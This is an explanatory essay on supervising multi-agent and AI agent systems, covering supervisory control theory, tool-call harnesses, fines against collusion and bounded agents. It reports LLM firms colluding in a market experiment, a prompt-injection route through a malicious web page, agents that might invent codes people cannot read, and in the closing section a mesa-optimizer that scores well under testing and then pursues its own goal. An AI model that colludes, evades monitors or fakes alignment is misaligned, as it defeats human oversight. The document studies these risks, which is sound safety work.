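Knowing each member's table may also not be enough to work out the team's table. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* gives an example in which Jack, Kate and Luke vote on whether to have a party. Suppose the majority decides and the worlds record only whether the party happens. Jack faces three kinds of environment: there is a party however he votes, there is no party however he votes, or his vote decides. Kate's table is the same. Together, Jack and Kate control whether the party happens, because two votes make a majority.

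Now suppose that a coin toss after the vote determines whether the majority decides or one voter becomes dictator. Jack and Kate each still face the same three kinds of environment, so their tables do not change. But the pair has lost control, because Luke might be the dictator. Someone who examined only their separate tables could not tell which procedure was in use.

If the worlds list who voted for the party, and not just whether it happened, Jack's and Kate's tables are enough to work out the pair's table. The method is to find every environment that fits both tables. In this case, only two of the 256 candidates fit, one for each of Luke's possible votes. For a team of software agents, the equivalent would be a log of which agent did what, in addition to the final result.

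When the records are too coarse, the same method includes every environment consistent with both tables, even ones that cannot occur. These extra environments can only reduce what the pair appears able to ensure. Under simple majority voting, for instance, the method includes environments in which Luke is dictator, so it would wrongly indicate that Jack and Kate cannot force a party. A designer can therefore rely on the method to confirm that two parts can guarantee something good, but not to confirm that they cannot force something bad.

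## Which rules can a supervisor guarantee?

A table of options treats buying as a single act, but in practice a buyer opens an order and the seller completes it later. Suppose a supervisor can stop a buyer from opening an order, but nobody can stop an open order from completing. The rule for the two buyers is still "at most one completed purchase". The supervisor can no longer enforce it by waiting for the first purchase to complete and then blocking the second, because the second order may already be open by then.

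In *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, Ramadge and Wonham survey supervisory control, the theory of such problems that they began in the 1980s. Events that a supervisor can block are *controllable*, and the rest are *uncontrollable*. *A Formal Comparison of Controllability Definitions for Deterministic and Nondeterministic Automata* compares this distinction roughly to the one between a machine's actuators and its sensors. A controller can hold back a motor, but it cannot stop a part from arriving at a sensor.

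The exact condition for an enforceable rule uses three sets. L contains every history (the sequence of events so far) that the components can produce without a supervisor. K contains the histories that the rule permits, including all their beginnings. Σᵤ contains the uncontrollable events. Writing su for the history s followed by the event u, the rule is enforceable if:

- for every s in K and every u in Σᵤ, if su is in L, then su is in K.

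A shorter way to write this is KΣᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K, which means that no unblockable event may lead from permitted to forbidden behaviour.

In *Marking Data-Informativity and Data-Driven Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, Liu, Fuchiwaki and Cai (2026) explain that this condition is necessary and sufficient, as long as K is not empty and the supervisor sees every event. If it holds, the supervisor can block exactly those controllable events that would leave K. If it fails, the system can reach a point where it has not yet broken the rule but the next event may break it, and the supervisor cannot block that event.

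### Working backwards from two purchases

Suppose each buyer can open at most one order. Without a supervisor, the pair can produce 19 histories, counting the empty one. Six of these contain two completed purchases and break the rule. The table lists seven of the 13 that obey it, and swapping A and B gives the other six.

| History so far | Completed purchases | What nobody can block next | In the largest enforceable version? |
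|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 0 | nothing | yes |
| **A opens** | 0 | A completes, making one | yes |
| **A opens, A completes** | 1 | nothing | yes |
| **A opens, B opens** | 0 | either order completes, then the other | no |
| **A opens, A completes, B opens** | 1 | B completes, making two | no |
| **A opens, B opens, A completes** | 1 | B completes, making two | no |
| **A opens, B opens, B completes** | 1 | A completes, making two | no |

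The last three rows show that the rule cannot be enforced as written. In each, one purchase has gone through, but another order is still open and may complete. The designer has to give up these three histories and their mirror images, six in all.

After removing them, the designer must also remove "A opens, B opens" and "B opens, A opens". These histories were acceptable at first because the next completion would bring the total only to one, but that completion now leads to a history that the designer has just removed. "A opens, A completes" can stay, because the only event that leads out of the permitted set is B opening an order, which the supervisor can block. The designer checks again and finds nothing more to remove.

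Five histories remain: one in which nothing has happened, two in which one buyer has opened an order, and two in which that order has also completed. The largest enforceable version of the rule therefore lets the buyers open only one order between them. Either buyer may open it, and the supervisor then permanently blocks the other.

This gives up eight histories that obey the original rule. Suppose sellers sometimes reject orders. If A and B both open orders, B's seller rejects B's order, and A's order completes, the buyers make only one purchase. The supervisor still has to prevent this harmless sequence because both orders might have completed. It can let the buyers try a second seller, but only after learning that the first has rejected their order, which may be too late for a short-lived offer.

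When the supervisor sees everything, a rule always has a largest enforceable version. If two versions are enforceable, so is the combined version that permits everything either one permits. Any history in the combined version belongs to one of the two, and uncontrollable events cannot lead out of the version it belongs to. Combining all the enforceable versions therefore gives the largest. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a robot has three safe routes to its goal, but on one of them a disturbance could push it into a danger zone. The largest enforceable version drops that route and keeps the other two.

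A supervisor that blocks every order also keeps the rule, so designers usually add a requirement that the system can always finish its task. This can mean removing more histories, since some are safe but leave the system unable to finish.

A supervisor could permit more if it could also force events to happen. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* considers supervisors that can force some events to happen before any others possible at that moment, including uncontrollable ones. If the supervisor could cancel B's open order as soon as A's completed, both buyers could have orders open at once. The theory assumes that the cancellation would take effect before B's seller could complete the order, which may not be true of a real online shop.

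The calculation is short for two buyers. According to Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, the work grows at most in proportion to the number of possible events times the square of the number of states. But the number of states can be enormous. Each buyer has no order, an open order, or a completed order, so 20 buyers have about 3.5 billion joint states.

Some rules need no such search. Gu and Zhu show that a single counter can enforce a limit if only controllable events count toward it. For example, a counter that starts at one can enforce "at most one order opened" for any number of buyers. The same method doesn't work for "at most one purchase completed", because completions are uncontrollable. It therefore helps to state limits in terms of steps a supervisor can refuse.

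### When the supervisor cannot see everything

A supervisor that misses some events may be unable to tell two histories apart, and must then make the same decision after both. The rule must therefore also be *observable*. If two permitted histories s and t look the same to the supervisor, and the rule permits a controllable event after s that can also happen after t, then the rule must permit that event after t too. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* gives the standard result that a supervisor can produce exactly the permitted behaviour if and only if the rule is both enforceable in the earlier sense and observable.

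For example, suppose A orders by telephone. The supervisor can close A's account in advance but cannot see when A opens an order, so it cannot tell whether A has opened one or nothing has happened. B is allowed to open an order in the second case but not in the first, so the supervisor can no longer enforce the largest enforceable version from before. Seeing A's order complete does not help, because B could already have opened one by then.

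Two weaker versions are still possible. The supervisor can keep A's account closed and let B buy, or keep B's closed and let A buy. Neither version includes the other, and the supervisor cannot allow both, so there is no longer a single largest version. As when A committed to waiting, the designer has to choose the buyer before seeing any offers.

Researchers sometimes restore a unique answer by requiring a stronger condition than observability. *Active prognosis and diagnosis of modular discrete-event systems* (2025) uses *normality*, under which a rule must permit any possible history that looks the same to the supervisor as a permitted one. For the buyers, A opening an order looks the same as nothing happening, so the rule must permit it. Only the version in which A buys and B never does can meet this condition. The designer gets a unique answer, but normality rules out the other version,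 which a supervisor could have enforced.

### When several supervisors each see a part

In a large system, each supervisor may see only part of what happens. Suppose one supervisor watches A and another watches B, and they cannot communicate. In the most studied arrangement, each can enable or disable an event, and the event cannot happen if either disables it.

Whether the supervisors can keep the rule then depends on which buyer each can block. If each can block only the buyer it watches, B's supervisor has the same problem as before, because it cannot detect whether A has already opened an order. If each can block the other buyer, they can keep the rule, because A's supervisor can block B when A opens an order, and B's supervisor can do the reverse. This assumes that blocking takes effect immediately. If it takes a second, both buyers can open orders within that second.

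The general condition for such an arrangement is *coobservability*. Roughly, whenever an event must be prevented, at least one supervisor able to block it must have seen enough to know that it should. *Relative Coobservability in Decentralized Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Cai, Zhang and Wonham, 2016) points out that combining two coobservable rules may give one that is not coobservable, so a rule does not always have a largest coobservable version either. The paper proposes relative coobservability, which guarantees a largest version. This condition is stricter than coobservability but less strict than the corresponding form of normality.

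Checking coobservability can also take a long time. *Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable* (Yin, 2026) reviews the known results for arrangements in which each supervisor only enables or disables. For a fixed number of supervisors, the checking time grows polynomially with the number of states. If the number of supervisors is not fixed, the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The known methods for such problems can take exponential time.

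The problem is harder when no single supervisor knows enough to decide but their combined records would be enough. *Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems* (Tripakis and Rudie, 2021) gives an example with strings made from two letters, which we can read as orders and payments. In a correct run, one payment follows each order, while a faulty run has extra payments at the end. One observer sees only the orders and the other only the payments.

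Suppose the run is "order, payment, payment". The first observer sees one order, as in a correct run with one purchase. The second sees two payments, as in a correct run with two purchases. Neither can tell that anything is wrong, but someone who compared the two counts would see that they differ.

No algorithm can decide, for every finite-state system, whether the observers' complete records would together distinguish good behaviour from bad, so the problem is called *undecidable*. *Equivalence of Decentralized Observation, Diagnosis, and Control Problems in Discrete-event Systems* (2022) credits this result to Tripakis and extends it to control by showing that observation problems reduce to control problems. By contrast, Tripakis and Rudie prove that an algorithm can decide whether at least one observer can always tell good behaviour from bad on its own. If so, observers with finite memory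 are enough.

Yin shows that the problem remains undecidable even when each of two observers sends a single bit instead of a record of unlimited length. A centre answers "yes" exactly when the bits differ, and the problem is to decide whether the observers can choose their bits so that the centre is always right. The proof uses an older undecidable problem, deciding whether a given set of replacement rules, such as exchanging "ab" and "ba", can turn one string into another.

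Yin attributes the contrast with the easier cases to how the centre combines the bits. When the centre uses a veto, one more vote to disable an event can never enable it. Yin's rule lacks this property because changing either bit reverses the answer, so the usual methods of checking do not work.

Few engineers would choose Yin's rule for a safety system, and Yin acknowledges that it looks unnatural for control. The result mainly limits general-purpose design tools. No tool can take any system and any way of combining messages and always determine whether suitable local decisions exist. A designer can avoid the problem by using vetoes, or by having all the components write to one log that a single supervisor reads before permitting anything. The log must be complete and up to date.

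### Agents without a fixed list of moves

The theory so far assumes that the designer can list every event. A language model can write almost anything, so nobody can list all its possible outputs. Gu and Zhu avoid this problem by supervising the model's tool calls rather than its text. Their software, which they call an execution harness, sits between the model and its tools and tries to match each proposed call to an entry on a finite list of actions. It refuses any call that matches no entry, or that the supervisor does not permit at that point. The supervisor can block the model's calls but not their results, human decisions or outside incidents.

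Gu and Zhu apply this to an agent that releases new software. The agent must not publish a release while an incident has frozen releases. Once a rollout starts, it completes by itself, even if an incident happens in the meantime. As with the buyers' open orders, no safe supervisor can let the agent start any rollout. If the designer had wrongly listed completion as something the supervisor can block, the calculation would have indicated that the agent could deploy safely.

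The solution is to have the rollout only prepare the release and to publish it with a separate call, which the supervisor can refuse. The model then has 32 reachable states, and the supervisor has to exclude only the two in which the agent has published during a freeze. Adding a final confirmation to each order would help the buyers in the same way, because both could reserve an item and the supervisor could refuse the second confirmation.

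The guarantee for the real system depends on four assumptions. The harness's record must be correct at the start, it must stay correct after every step, it must include every fact on which safety depends, and no action or outside event may bypass the harness. Gu and Zhu show that each assumption is necessary. For example, the guarantee fails if the harness treats a call that deletes the live database as one that deletes a test copy, if the agent can reach the deployment service directly from a command line, or if the agent can rewrite the harness.

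Gu and Zhu think the part that matches calls to actions is the most likely to make errors. Their method therefore leaves the difficulty of open-ended behaviour in place but concentrates much of it in one component that engineers can inspect. The supervisor also does not check what a call contains, so a software patch with a hidden back door can pass if the agent submits it at the right time.

A language model may also retry after a refusal, which requires another call to the model. In an example from Gu and Zhu, an agent can go straight to its goal or pass through a room where it may request a forbidden action. The most permissive supervisor lets the agent enter the room, because entering is safe, and then refuses the forbidden action every time the agent requests it.

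If the agent tries to enter the room half the time and requests the forbidden action 99% of the time once inside, it needs an average of 51 calls to finish under a supervisor that refuses only the forbidden action, but two under one that refuses entry. If the agent almost always tries to enter and then behaves well, refusing entry raises the average from two calls to 100. These figures assume that a refusal does not change how likely the agent is to make each choice. Both supervisors prevent the forbidden action whether or not this assumption holds.

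Even when every type of action is on a list, the data inside the actions may not be, since a payment can go to any recipient and an email can contain any text. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) considers a gate that can refuse any action before it happens and has reliable answers to the questions its rules depend on. Such a gate can enforce a rule without interfering with acceptable behaviour only if every violation is recognisable at some definite point and the gate's memory can keep track of the information the rule depends on. A daily limit on payments to each recipient meets both conditions, because the gate only needs a running total for each recipient. The gate cannot enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" in this way, because it cannot undo a payment if the confirmation never comes, and blocking the payment may prevent an acceptable transaction.

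Ray also shows that rules can't always be checked in advance. If rules can raise and lower two counters and test whether they are zero, no algorithm can determine for every set of rules whether it forbids anything. A more limited rule language, in which counters only go up and rules compare them only with fixed limits, avoids this problem and still covers spending caps and rules such as "send nothing after the user revokes access".

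Other rules need judgment, for example about whether an email contains private information. Ray tested 23 models as judges on 132 short task descriptions, 35 of which were violations. When the target was to miss at most 5% of violations, the calibration method blocked everything, whichever judge it used. This is probably due more to the small sample than to the judges, since each calibration had only about half of the 35 violations available.

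Ray's test with a working agent is more informative. In 949 runs without a gate, 45 attacks succeeded. With a gate based on a small model, only four did, but the gate blocked 78% of the agent's calls and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate comparison on 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and five succeeded only with it. Blocking one action had changed what the agent did next, so records of an agent working without a supervisor do not reliably predict how it will behave with one.

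Liu and colleagues ask what a designer can guarantee with records of a system's behaviour but no model of it. The designer still needs to know the full list of events and which of them are controllable. The supervisor must work for every system that fits the records, so if an uncontrollable event would break the rule, the designer must know that it cannot happen at that point, not just that it has never been seen there. If B's orders have never completed at a weekend, the designer still cannot assume that they never will.

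A system's model can also be wrong. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (Shih, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines a small manufacturing cell with one machine and a buffer that holds one part. Even this system has 2¹⁰¹ sets of deviations from its model, most of them physically impossible. Shih and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to list the realistic deviations, then used exact methods to check the supervisor against its list. The list had 18 deviations, and the supervisor kept the buffer from overflowing even when 15 of them were possible together.

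In one of the remaining deviations, a part failed to unload from the buffer. The supervisor treated the part as gone and let another one in, which made the buffer overflow. The exact check covers only the deviations on the list, so it will miss any realistic fault that the language model leaves out.

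## Should limits be built in or enforced by penalties?

A supervisor that blocks the second order makes the rule impossible to break, as long as its model of the system is right. A designer can instead leave the forbidden act possible and penalize it. For the two buyers, this could mean letting both orders go through and fining whoever bought second.

Researchers who study rules for groups of agents call built-in limits *regimentation* and the use of penalties *enforcement*. In *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre report the common view that regimentation makes a system more predictable but less flexible and less efficient. Some limits cannot be built in. A library, for example, cannot make it impossible to keep a book for more than two weeks, so it has to rely on something like a late fee.

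Grossi and colleagues also describe a third option, which is to check a condition after an act and undo the act if the condition fails. If a rule forbids throwing a six, the only way to prevent one is to forbid throwing the dice, but a referee can allow the throw and cancel it if a six comes up. For the two buyers, undoing works if sellers give refunds. Both purchases still stand until one is refunded, however, so this option fails if the account cannot be overdrawn even briefly.

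Flexibility is valuable partly because designers make mistakes in the rules. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that constraints can cover every situation exactly only in small, controlled environments. Their examples include a driverless taxi that breaks the speed limit because its passenger has a medical emergency, and a robot guide dog that refuses to cross on a green light because a car is running the red. A taxi that could not speed would fail its passenger, and its designer would learn less, since agents that break a rule for good reasons show that the rule may need changing.

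### Traffic laws for robots

A built-in limit does not need a supervisor. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) proposes *social laws*, restrictions that programmers build into every agent before the system starts. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, the robots avoid head-on collisions without a traffic controller or negotiations.

Social laws are a compromise between two extremes. One programmer could plan every robot's movements, but this is impractical when many people program the robots and new ones keep arriving. At the other extreme, everyone could program their robots freely and let the robots resolve conflicts as they arise. A central controller might then receive too many requests to handle, or the robots might have to negotiate at every step.

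Shoham and Tennenholtz worked out traffic laws for robots on an n by n grid of points, like the aisles of a warehouse. Each robot receives destinations at unpredictable times and can move to a neighbouring point or stay where it is. Two robots collide if they are at the same point.

The first law is for robots that cannot sense one another. Every robot must keep moving along the same loop, which passes through every point on the grid. The robots never collide, and on an n by n grid each reaches any destination in at most about n² steps. But on a grid of 100 by 100 points, a robot could need 9,999 steps to reach the point just behind it. The law also leaves the robots no choice about how to move.

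The second law is for robots that can detect others one point away. It lays a network of one-way streets over the grid, and the robot that reaches a junction first goes first. A robot may turn between rows and columns only a few times, and it must follow a fixed procedure inside the blocks between the streets. Otherwise it plans its own route. If there are few robots compared with the size of the grid, a trip that would take t steps on an empty grid takes at most about t + 2n. A trip of n steps therefore takes at most about 3n steps, which is far fewer than n² on a large grid. The longer trips use little extra energy because a robot can switch off its engine during the long waits.

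A little sensing thus allows a much less restrictive law, and the same is true for the buyers. If neither buyer can see the other's orders, the law has to specify in advance who may buy. If they can see each other's orders, the law could let A order only in the morning and B only in the afternoon, and forbid further orders once either has ordered. They can never order at the same moment, so the rule holds, and either of them could be the buyer.

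A law can also be too strict. Forbidding all movement would prevent every collision. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore choose a set of important states, such as the robots' possible destinations, and call a law *useful* if it meets this condition:

- for any two important states s₁ and s₂, an agent in s₁ has a legal plan that is certain to reach s₂, whatever the other agents legally do.

In terms of Cartesian frames, a law removes rows from each agent's table by forbidding some of the agent's options, and removes columns by forbidding some of what the others might do. A useful law removes enough columns to make each agent's plans reliable while leaving the rows those plans need.

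Finding a useful law is *NP-complete* in general. A computer can check a proposed law quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The search is hard because one plan may work only if the law forbids an action that another plan needs.

Shoham and Tennenholtz identify some easier cases. Suppose that only a few actions can change any given state. The time needed to find a law then grows only polynomially with the number of states if three conditions hold: there is a fixed limit on the number of important states, each plan passes through a predictable sequence of states, and the plans are short. If any one of these conditions fails, the problem is NP-complete again. Finding a law is also easier if each agent consists of a few simple components and only a few laws affect each component. Even in the hard cases, the designer has to find a law only once, before the system starts.

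When several laws are useful, the designer has to choose one. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) propose choosing the law that constrains the agents least, because it leaves them the most room to adapt when their abilities or goals change.

All these results assume that every agent obeys, which is reasonable when one team writes all the programs. But Tennenholtz (1998) points out that if different people design the agents, obeying some laws may be irrational. For example, a designer has a reason to let a robot drive the wrong way down an empty street if this saves time. In *Enforceable Social Laws*, Boella and van der Torre (2005) therefore add a control system that can impose sanctions, and they consider what happens when it cannot observe everything.

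### When does a penalty deter?

Suppose a part gains g by breaking a rule, the chance of detection is p, and the penalty is F. If the part keeps its gain even when caught, it can expect g − pF from breaking the rule and nothing from obeying. A part that tries to maximise its expected score will therefore obey if

pF > g.

For example, suppose B has already bought something, and A sees an offer that would add 40 points to A's score. To deter A, the penalty must exceed 80 points if the supervisor detects half of all violations, and 400 if it detects one in ten.

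The penalty can be lower if the supervisor also cancels the purchases it detects. A then keeps the gain only if it escapes detection, so the condition becomes pF > (1 − p)g. The penalty has to exceed 40 points when the supervisor detects half of all violations, but it still has to exceed 360 when the supervisor detects one in ten. Cancelling purchases makes little difference when detection is poor.

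The designer also doesn't know what offers A will see. With a penalty of 100 points and a 50% chance of detection, A will break the rule whenever an offer is worth more than 50 points. The designer may want this if a second purchase is merely inconvenient and the penalty reflects the inconvenience, but it is unacceptable if there is no money for a second purchase.

Setting an enormous penalty causes other problems. Grossi and colleagues note that an agent that has already broken the rule may have no incentive left to behave well. If A loses everything it has for its first violation, it has nothing more to lose for a second. Mistaken penalties can also deter permitted actions. If the supervisor wrongly punishes 5% of permitted orders and the penalty is 400 points, A loses an average of 20 points per permitted order, so it will ignore any permitted offer worth less than that. Idowu, Almasoud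 and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, similarly warn that harsh sanctions against collusion may discourage agents from cooperating legitimately.

Penalties do not deter a part that is indifferent to them. Slavkovik and colleagues give the example of a driverless car whose owner wants it to speed to show everyone that they can afford the fines. Penalties also can't deter a script that places orders at random, because fines don't affect its choices.

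An agent's developer may also escape a penalty. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer could change 1% of a punished model's parameters and release it under a new name, without its bad record. It may also be unclear whom to punish, because several agents can come to coordinate without any of them having an identifiable plan.

Collusion changes both the gain from breaking a limit and the chance of being caught. Suppose the supervisor detects A's extra purchase half the time, mostly because B reports it. A offers B 10 of its 40 points to keep quiet, and the chance of detection falls to 5%. A's gain drops to 30 points, but the penalty needed to deter A rises from 80 to 600. Idowu and colleagues suggest borrowing a remedy from competition law, which spares the first member of a cartel to confess. If both buyers face a penalty for hiding the purchase, each risks being penalized if the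 other reports it first.

Penalties work most directly when they are part of how an agent learns. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation in which pricing programs learned by trial and error to keep prices high without any agreement. The researchers penalized programs during learning for pricing above the market average. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty increased, and large penalties almost eliminated it. A language model that is not in training only reads about its fines, so it is less clear that fines will change its behavior.

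### Fines against a written rule

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language models that ran competing firms. In each run, two firms sold the same two products. Every round, each firm chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The firms did not talk to each other, but they could see the last 30 rounds of prices, quantities and profits, and they kept notes on their plans. They could collude by dividing the market, each concentrating on one product.

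The experiment compared firms with no rule against collusion, firms whose prompts contained a prohibition, and firms that faced fines. Each condition had 90 runs across six pairings of three models. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues graded collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

| | No rule | Written rule | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average collusion grade** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| **Runs with strong or severe collusion** | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
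| **Runs with severe collusion** | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

In the third condition, an ordinary program checked the public market data for signs of collusion. It first issued a warning. For further violations, it fined the firm 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200, and could eventually suspend it for several rounds. A firm that went back to competing could earn credits that reduced its penalties. The program sent both firms a notice about their status each round. Apart from suspensions, it did not restrict their production decisions.

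The deterrence condition helps explain why the fines escalate. Suppose dividing the market raises a firm's profit by half, so a third of its total profit comes from collusion. A 35% fine removes this extra profit only if detection is almost certain. If the program catches half the violations, a 35% fine costs the firm an average of 17.5% of its profit, which is too little to deter it. A 75% fine costs an average of 37.5%, which is enough.

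The written rule had little effect on average, but its effect varied between models. When two copies of Grok-4 Fast competed, the rule lowered the grade from 3.20 to 2.40, but with two copies of GPT-5 Mini, the grade rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Fines lowered the grade in all six pairings. Forgetting probably doesn't explain why the written rule failed, since the rule was in the firms' prompts throughout, but forgetting could be a further problem in longer tasks. Wibowo and Polyzos (2026) point out in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* that safety instructions can drop out of the limited text a model can take in, and they recommend external checks.

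The experiment is good evidence that enforcement can work better than a written rule alone, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the fines. Firms also learned from the notices what the program was monitoring and how to recover their good standing. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues chose the settings for the fines after preliminary runs, whereas the written rule was a single fixed text. The experiment used small, fast models from 2025, and newer models may respond to written rules differently.

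The grades also measure only how far the firms specialised and how concentrated each market was, so two firms that each cut their output of both products to keep prices high could get a grade of 0. Total profits were 16% lower than with no rule, but the fines may account for some of that fall. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds.

Violations were common in the runs with fines. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines in all, but about a quarter of the runs still ended in strong or severe collusion. Penalties like these suit rules for which some violations are acceptable. They are also one of the few ways to enforce a rule against collusion, because each firm's output may be legal in itself and the problem appears only in the pattern over many rounds, which leaves a supervisor no particular act to block. The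 buyers' rule is different because the second order is a specific act that the supervisor can refuse.

### Limiting every part

Designers can also combine both approaches and apply them to every part of a system. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, a 2026 position paper by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, recommends this instead of building ever more capable single agents. In a *bounded multi-agent system*, designers limit what each agent can do, and the agents achieve more by working together.

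An agent is bounded, relative to a set of goals, if limits on its information, design, resources or permitted actions stop it from achieving all those goals perfectly. A calculator is almost perfect at arithmetic but cannot prove theorems. Agents with the same goal can also have different bounds. For example, restricting thinking time would limit a chess program that searches ahead, but not one that looks up stored positions.

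Hyland and colleagues distinguish hard bounds from soft ones. Hard bounds include a short list of permitted actions, a fixed computing budget and a ban on outside communication. Soft bounds include penalties for having a large impact and incentives to settle for a good enough result. Soft bounds don't restrain an agent that is indifferent to the penalty or incentive.

The agents also need narrow interfaces that specify what each agent accepts and returns, and which tools and data it may use. Designers can then split up dangerous combinations of access. Hyland and colleagues give the example of an office assistant that can read private data, read untrusted web pages and send messages to anyone. A malicious web page could instruct it to send the private data to an attacker.

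Giving these three abilities to separate agents is not enough if the agents can send each other any text, because the malicious instruction can then pass from one to the next. A narrow interface might allow the agent that reads web pages to return only a price and a delivery date. For the two buyers, one component could read offers while another held the payment details and accepted only an item number and a price.

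The orchestrator needs limits too. If it can see all the information and use all the tools, the system again contains one agent with broad powers, even if the others are limited. Hyland and colleagues suggest limiting orchestrators to assigning tasks, having several orchestrators check one another, and referring safety-critical decisions to people. An orchestrator that only assigns tasks could still do harm by dividing a dangerous project into harmless-looking pieces, so someone also has to examine how the pieces fit together.

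Hyland and colleagues admit that their approach means "reduced general capability per unit of compute", and they consider the trade-off well worth making. They offer no experiment that measures the reduction. They also accept that single agents are more efficient for some tasks, especially those whose steps depend on one another, and recommend choosing the design to suit the task. They would use a general agent when open-ended research or complex planning needs one, but as a deliberate choice.

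A more serious objection is that useful and dangerous abilities overlap. An agent that can plan a software release may also be able to plan an attack. Hyland and colleagues reply that designers can separate planning from carrying out the plan, and proposing an action from approving it. This reply is persuasive for actions that go through a tool, since refusing a tool call doesn't make the agent less capable. It is less persuasive when the plan itself is dangerous, because an agent that is only allowed to write text can still give the plan to someone who will use it.

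Critics also worry that a system of many agents will be harder to understand than a single model. Hyland and colleagues answer that people can read the messages between agents, while a large model's internal workings are difficult to interpret. But this depends on the messages staying readable, and Hyland and colleagues ask how to stop agents under tight communication limits from developing codes that people cannot read. Limits meant to help control the agents could therefore make them harder to monitor.

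Groups of agents can also fail in ways that single agents do not. One agent's bad output can mislead the others, and several agents together may be able to break into a computer system that none could break into alone. Using several agents as a safeguard helps less if they all make the same mistakes, which is likely when they run on the same model. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge these risks and call for tests of the whole system as well as its parts.

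### Shaping the environment or capping the numbers

Limits on each agent are harder to apply when the agents belong to different companies. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) argues that making individual agents safe is essential but not enough. It imagines a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return with a full catch. If the ten go unpunished, fewer boats may turn back next time. AI agents that respect a rule could likewise lose business to agents that ignore it.

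Bariach and Law therefore want as much investment in the conditions and incentives under which agents interact as in the agents themselves. Reputation and law give people more reason to show restraint, but AI agents do not yet have an equivalent. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that people without a common power over them live in constant conflict, and Bariach and Law fear a digital version of this.

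The fishing example identifies a real weakness of social laws, which is that obeying may stop being worthwhile when others disobey. It is an analogy, though, and not evidence that agents will behave this way. The market experiment gives the proposal some support, because fines and notices changed how the models behaved without changing the models themselves. But the researchers ran the whole market, and no single operator can observe every agent on the open internet and collect the fines.

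Davenport, who wants the law to forbid large swarms, is more concerned with whether people can monitor the agents. He cites a Google DeepMind article that draws on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources. The article identifies ease of monitoring as the most important factor in whether shared governance can work. It relies on agents to monitor one another but describes how they would do this as an unsolved problem. Davenport concludes that people have to do the monitoring, which limits how many agents there can be.

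Under the deterrence condition, the penalty must grow with the number of agents once a person can no longer check every action. Suppose a person can check 100 actions a day and each agent takes ten. With ten agents, the person can check everything, so the penalty only has to exceed the gain from breaking a rule. With 1,000 agents, the person can check 1% of the actions, so the penalty has to exceed 100 times the gain.

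To support the proposal, Davenport lists incidents that include an attack by a swarm of OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a site for sharing code. These incidents show that large groups can cause harm, but without a comparison to small groups, they don't show that size was the cause. A cap would also give up major benefits. Davenport himself mentions that about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics. Yet OpenAI could not rule out that those agents had used data from a researcher who was close to a solution, which supports the point that such groups are hard to monitor.

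Capping the number of agents is also a crude way to limit monitoring work. Ten agents that each take 1,000 actions a day produce as much to check as 1,000 agents that each take ten. Dave Feineman, a reader of Davenport's post, remarked that AI developers seem to set no cost-based limit on computing, though such a limit could restrain runaway tests. A fixed budget for computing or actions would limit a fast agent as well as a large group, and a supervisor could enforce it by refusing further calls once the budget ran out.

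## Why would a part work against the whole?

The firms in the market experiment were rivals from the start, but parts built to help a single system can also come to work against it, even if nobody gave them conflicting aims. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls the problem of preventing this *subsystem alignment*.

### Judging a part by a proxy

The argument starts with an agent that does not yet know how to solve a problem. It has to divide the problem and hand the pieces to internal processes. An agent that builds houses, for example, might start a process that designs stairs. If that process had the full goal of building a good house, it would be a second house-builder inside the agent, and the problem would be no smaller. So the agent gives the process a simpler goal and judges it by a simpler measure, a *proxy* for what the agent needs.

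Demski and Garrabrant ask how an agent can get a subsystem to do X rather than "convince the wider system that I'm doing X". Suppose the two buyers' system is meant to save money and scores A by the discount it gets, the list price minus the price paid. A can then raise its score by choosing sellers that inflate their list prices, even if it pays more. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once something optimises for it.

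When people design every subsystem themselves, they may be able to close such gaps, and Demski and Garrabrant think this case might not be very hard. But once an agent has divided its problem as far as it knows how, it must *search*, trying many candidates and keeping those that score well. Machine learning already works this way, because searching for a good translation program is easier than writing one. If the search is powerful enough, the candidate it keeps may itself search for ways to achieve some objective. Demski and Garrabrant call the outer search the *base optimizer* and the inner one a *mesa-optimizer*.

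The mesa-optimizer's objective must have produced good scores in the cases the base optimizer checked, but it can differ from the base optimizer's objective. For example, a search for something that makes good pizza might find an optimizer that aims to knead dough, because kneading led to good pizza in training. That optimizer would waste flour in a kitchen that uses ready-made bases. A more capable mesa-optimizer might recognise that the base optimizer is testing it, score well to be kept, and pursue its own objective once the testing ends. This is a version of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a *treacherous turn*.

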